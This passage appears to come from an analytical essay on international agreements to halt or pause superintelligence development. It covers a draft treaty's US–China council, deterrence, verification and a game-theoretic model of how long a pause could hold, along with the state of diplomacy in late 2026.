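Hugging Face's use of open-weight models against its attackers suggests that better defences could reduce the need for restraint. Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough. Software may eventually become very hard to attack, but AI could learn to exploit its flaws before anyone has fixed them all, and some weapons, such as engineered diseases, may always be easier to use than to stop. By their definition, no defence could stop a superintelligence, though critics can reasonably dispute whether anyone could build one.

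A country could deter rivals from building superintelligence without their consent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which each country threatens to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence. A country could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every country believed the threat, none would gain by starting such a project.

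Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks fail, leaving only missiles. A country might also wrongly conclude that its rival was secretly training a forbidden model and start a war over an ordinary data centre. The threat works only if governments already believe their rivals fear superintelligence enough to attack. The draft treaty shares some of these risks, because its members could also disrupt a forbidden project by force, but its inspections would let them check a suspicion first.

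Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could still allow time for safety research and negotiations. They doubt it could work permanently, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers advance AI without large data centres, making their projects harder for other countries to find and therefore to threaten.

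## Who would decide under an international AI agreement?

Governments that agreed to limit AI would still have decisions to make after signing, such as how far to lower the limits as training methods improved and whether a suspicious data centre had broken them. The draft treaty for a worldwide halt gives nearly all of these decisions to the United States and China.

### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council appoints for four years and can dismiss. Other countries join the treaty without a vote.

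| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the limits on training | The technical body proposes, the Council approves | Either Council member |
| Change the limits in an emergency | The director-general, for up to thirty days | Either Council member |
| Allow a training run between the monitored level and the ban | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |
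| Inspect a suspected site | The Council | Either Council member |
| Declare a violation | The Council | Either Council member |
| Amend the treaty | The Council | Either Council member |
| Use force against a dangerous project | Any member country, as a last resort | Nobody beforehand, though the Council reviews it afterwards |

Nobody could outvote the United States or China. They would delegate at most the emergency power, and either could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days were up. The other members would cede decision authority. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the two Council members agreed on it.

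Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protecting against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. But it also lets one country block stricter limits. Suppose a new method makes training three times as efficient, and the director-general cuts the limits to a third. If either Council member withholds its approval, the old limits return after thirty days, and developers can legally get three times as much out of training as before. The drafters could avoid this by keeping an emergency cut in force until both members agreed to lift it, but each government would then risk being stuck with a limit it thought mistaken.

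The consensus rule makes no exception for a country under suspicion, so the United States and China could each refuse an inspection of their own sites. Baruch wanted to remove this kind of veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having each country verify compliance through its own intelligence agencies and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. A refusal would also look suspicious, and the other country could respond by leaving the treaty or acting alone. Between the two leading powers, the treaty would therefore depend more on what each could do to the other than on impartial judgement.

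For other members, the Council would be much more like a court. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, although it could object to particular inspectors. The Council could order no more than twenty inspections a year in any one country. If it found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

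### Outsiders and countries that leave

The draft allows cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. The attacking country would need credible evidence and would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to state publicly what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government.

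Non-members would not have consented to the treaty, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify attacking them, and they extend that right to pre-emptive attacks. States and lawyers disagree about whether international law permits force that early. Only members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack, so an attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed non-member could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

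A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or send them to places the Council approved. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

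They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI data centres. A country that left the agreement would then risk losing its data centres. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, also starts with the United States and China. Under the plan, as described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work openly. Unlike Plan A's pause, the draft treaty's halt has no planned end date, so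 either Council member could prolong it by refusing to lift it.

### Speed or consent?

Scher and colleagues want a small council because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer countries must approve each change. If each country has an independent 90% chance of accepting a necessary change in time, the chance that all accept is 81% with two countries but only 12% with twenty. A larger council could vote by majority, but then the majority could outvote the United States or China, and neither would be likely to join on those terms. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, each of which would gain a veto.

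The main objection is that a halt would affect billions of people whose governments had no vote on it. A country without an AI industry might give up medical advances for decades while the two countries furthest ahead decided when the halt should end. The draft suggests some conditions for ending it, including years of success in solving alignment problems, but leaves the details open. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it privileged five countries, and the AI treaty would privilege two.

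A United Nations body could give more countries a say, but if the Security Council enforced the body's decisions, the United States and China would keep their vetoes, and Russia, Britain and France would have them too. A compromise based on the Montreal Protocol could require both leading powers and a majority of the other members to approve amendments to an AI treaty. The other members could then block a change that harmed them, though decisions would take longer.

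The United States and China also disagree about how much international control of AI they want. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight. Two years earlier, their positions were reversed.

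Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of the treaty's measures, such as gathering AI chips in a few places and tracking researchers. But they argue that the risk of authoritarian rule is greater without a treaty, because a handful of people might control a superintelligence. They add that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency could limit abuse.

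This reply is persuasive if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If not, the treaty would add surveillance without preventing a greater concentration of power. The reply also compares the treaty with an almost unregulated race, although national laws could limit the power of AI companies without a worldwide halt. Shared control would do little to protect people in the United States or China if their own government abused its powers, because the Council could not act against that government without its consent.

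### What can inspectors verify?

The same chips can train a new model, which the draft treaty restricts, or run an existing one, which it permits, so finding a large data centre does not show what its computers are doing. Engineers are working on chips that could securely report how they are being used, but Scher and colleagues say such methods are at an early stage. For now, inspectors would probably need continuous access to the chips. Before a medium-sized training run, they would also examine its code and data and check that it used only approved methods.

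Inspectors can therefore learn a lot about sites a government has declared. Showing that no undeclared site exists is much harder, and the treaty would depend on intelligence agencies, records of chip sales and whistleblowers to do it. Scher and colleagues propose banning retaliation against whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum.

Research is even harder to check. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential to building the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large secret project, but they are less confident that it would notice a small one.

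Even if perfect monitoring showed that every country was keeping to the limits, the limits might still be unsafe. The technical body would therefore test permitted models and recommend lower limits if the models were more capable than expected.

A government must also know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to a rival that it is complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this in two stages. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its AI industry. The states then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them builds AGI. Without domestic oversight, neither state can make a believable promise to hold back, even if both want to. The Chinese factories that made CFC-11 illegally show how companies can undermine their government's promise.

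RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports. When two rival countries negotiate, the one with more to lose from openness limits what they can agree on, so the other may benefit from helping it build its system of oversight. But RAND also finds that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a violator.

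### How long could a pause hold?

Gan also studies the time left to respond, but finds that it can shrink even when neither country is advancing. In his model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, pause AI development but continue safety research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. So if the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, the leader would have twelve months to find out and restart.

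The model gives each country these payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures come from assumptions about what governments value. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control unless one country gets ahead unopposed. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

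If the leader catches the other country cheating in time, it restarts, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1. If the probability of being caught is p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. This falls below the 2.5 from complying once p exceeds about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it would miss most cases.

Countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond. If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32% chance, m × w must be at least 0.383. With twelve months to respond, m must be 0.032, and with six months it must be twice that. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, or about 0.86 at the start. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a mutual pause compared with a race.

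Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though neither country uses it to advance. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster, and deterring it requires more intensive monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Months left to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
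| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the leader has 6.9 months to respond and the cost of monitoring reaches 1.5. After that, both countries would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring.

If monitoring costs half as much, countries need only 3.4 months to respond, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the follower could no longer catch up before the 36-month pause is scheduled to end. If monitoring costs twice as much, countries need 13.8 months to respond, which is more than they have even at the start, so voluntary cooperation is impossible.

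Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation holds only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Limiting the growth of computing power should help too, since cooperation holds only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

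Plan A's five-year pause would therefore last over three years longer than cooperation does in the base example. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues could last for decades, but it would also restrict research and control the chip supply, which might slow a secret project.

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are. Gan's model shows why a truce between close rivals may also be harder to enforce. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. That is too fast for an agreement at the model's base cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the two could at least begin one.

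The exact dates can change sharply with the model's inputs, which are illustrative, and Gan does not present them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. In the AI Futures Project scenario on which he bases the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has reduced the danger. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation ends almost immediately because countries gain too little from it to justify the monitoring.

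In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first.

Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being detected in time to stop it. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. If a single secret project could cause an irreversible disaster, governments might want this extra protection but be unwilling to accept that loss.

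### Is restraint already in both countries' interest?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An article in Fortune (2026) similarly describes the two countries' competition as a stag hunt (an assurance game). One benefit of cooperation, according to the article, is avoiding mistakes such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

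*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding the danger of a surprise attack makes the conflict worse, while adding risks that threaten both countries could make cooperation possible.

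In Gan's model, whether a country gains by cheating depends on how large governments believe those shared risks are. In the base example, they believe a country advancing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each country prefers a mutual pause to a race but would gain even more by cheating. If they believe the chance is above 34%, a successful secret advance is worth less than a mutual pause. At 35%, for example, it is worth 2.45, compared with 2.5 for the pause. Each country would then want to hold back as long as it was sure the other would, as Martin and Kelly's conclusion suggests. But a race remains a possible outcome in the model even with enough monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to advance will do the same.

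### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Bill notes in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States and China went a little further when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. According to the American account, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. According to the Chinese account, the countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification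 and would not restrain either country's AI development. It compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid misunderstandings during the Cold War.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that begins with similar steps. The early steps are communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training and tests of verification follow later. Of these steps, the September agreement covers only the communication channel.

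China may also suspect that limits would preserve the American lead. In October 2026, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, warned that arms-control language could be used to write existing technological inequalities into international rules. The article said China would not give up its right to develop advanced technology, but it supported cooperation on reporting incidents and testing AI agents that might exceed their permissions.

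Some AI companies now want governments to restrain them. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the US government should be able to block training or releases, according to an Axios report republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also suggested independent audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

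David Sacks called Amodei's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. An American law would also bind only companies within U.S. jurisdiction. But it could create the domestic oversight that RAND considers necessary before a country can prove its restraint to a rival. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for slower development, Axios reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

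Under the September agreement, neither the United States nor China has ceded any decision about AI to the other or to a joint body. European Union members have gone further by accepting the AI Act, which binds them all. The act regulates how companies develop and sell AI, but it sets no international limit on how capable AI may become.
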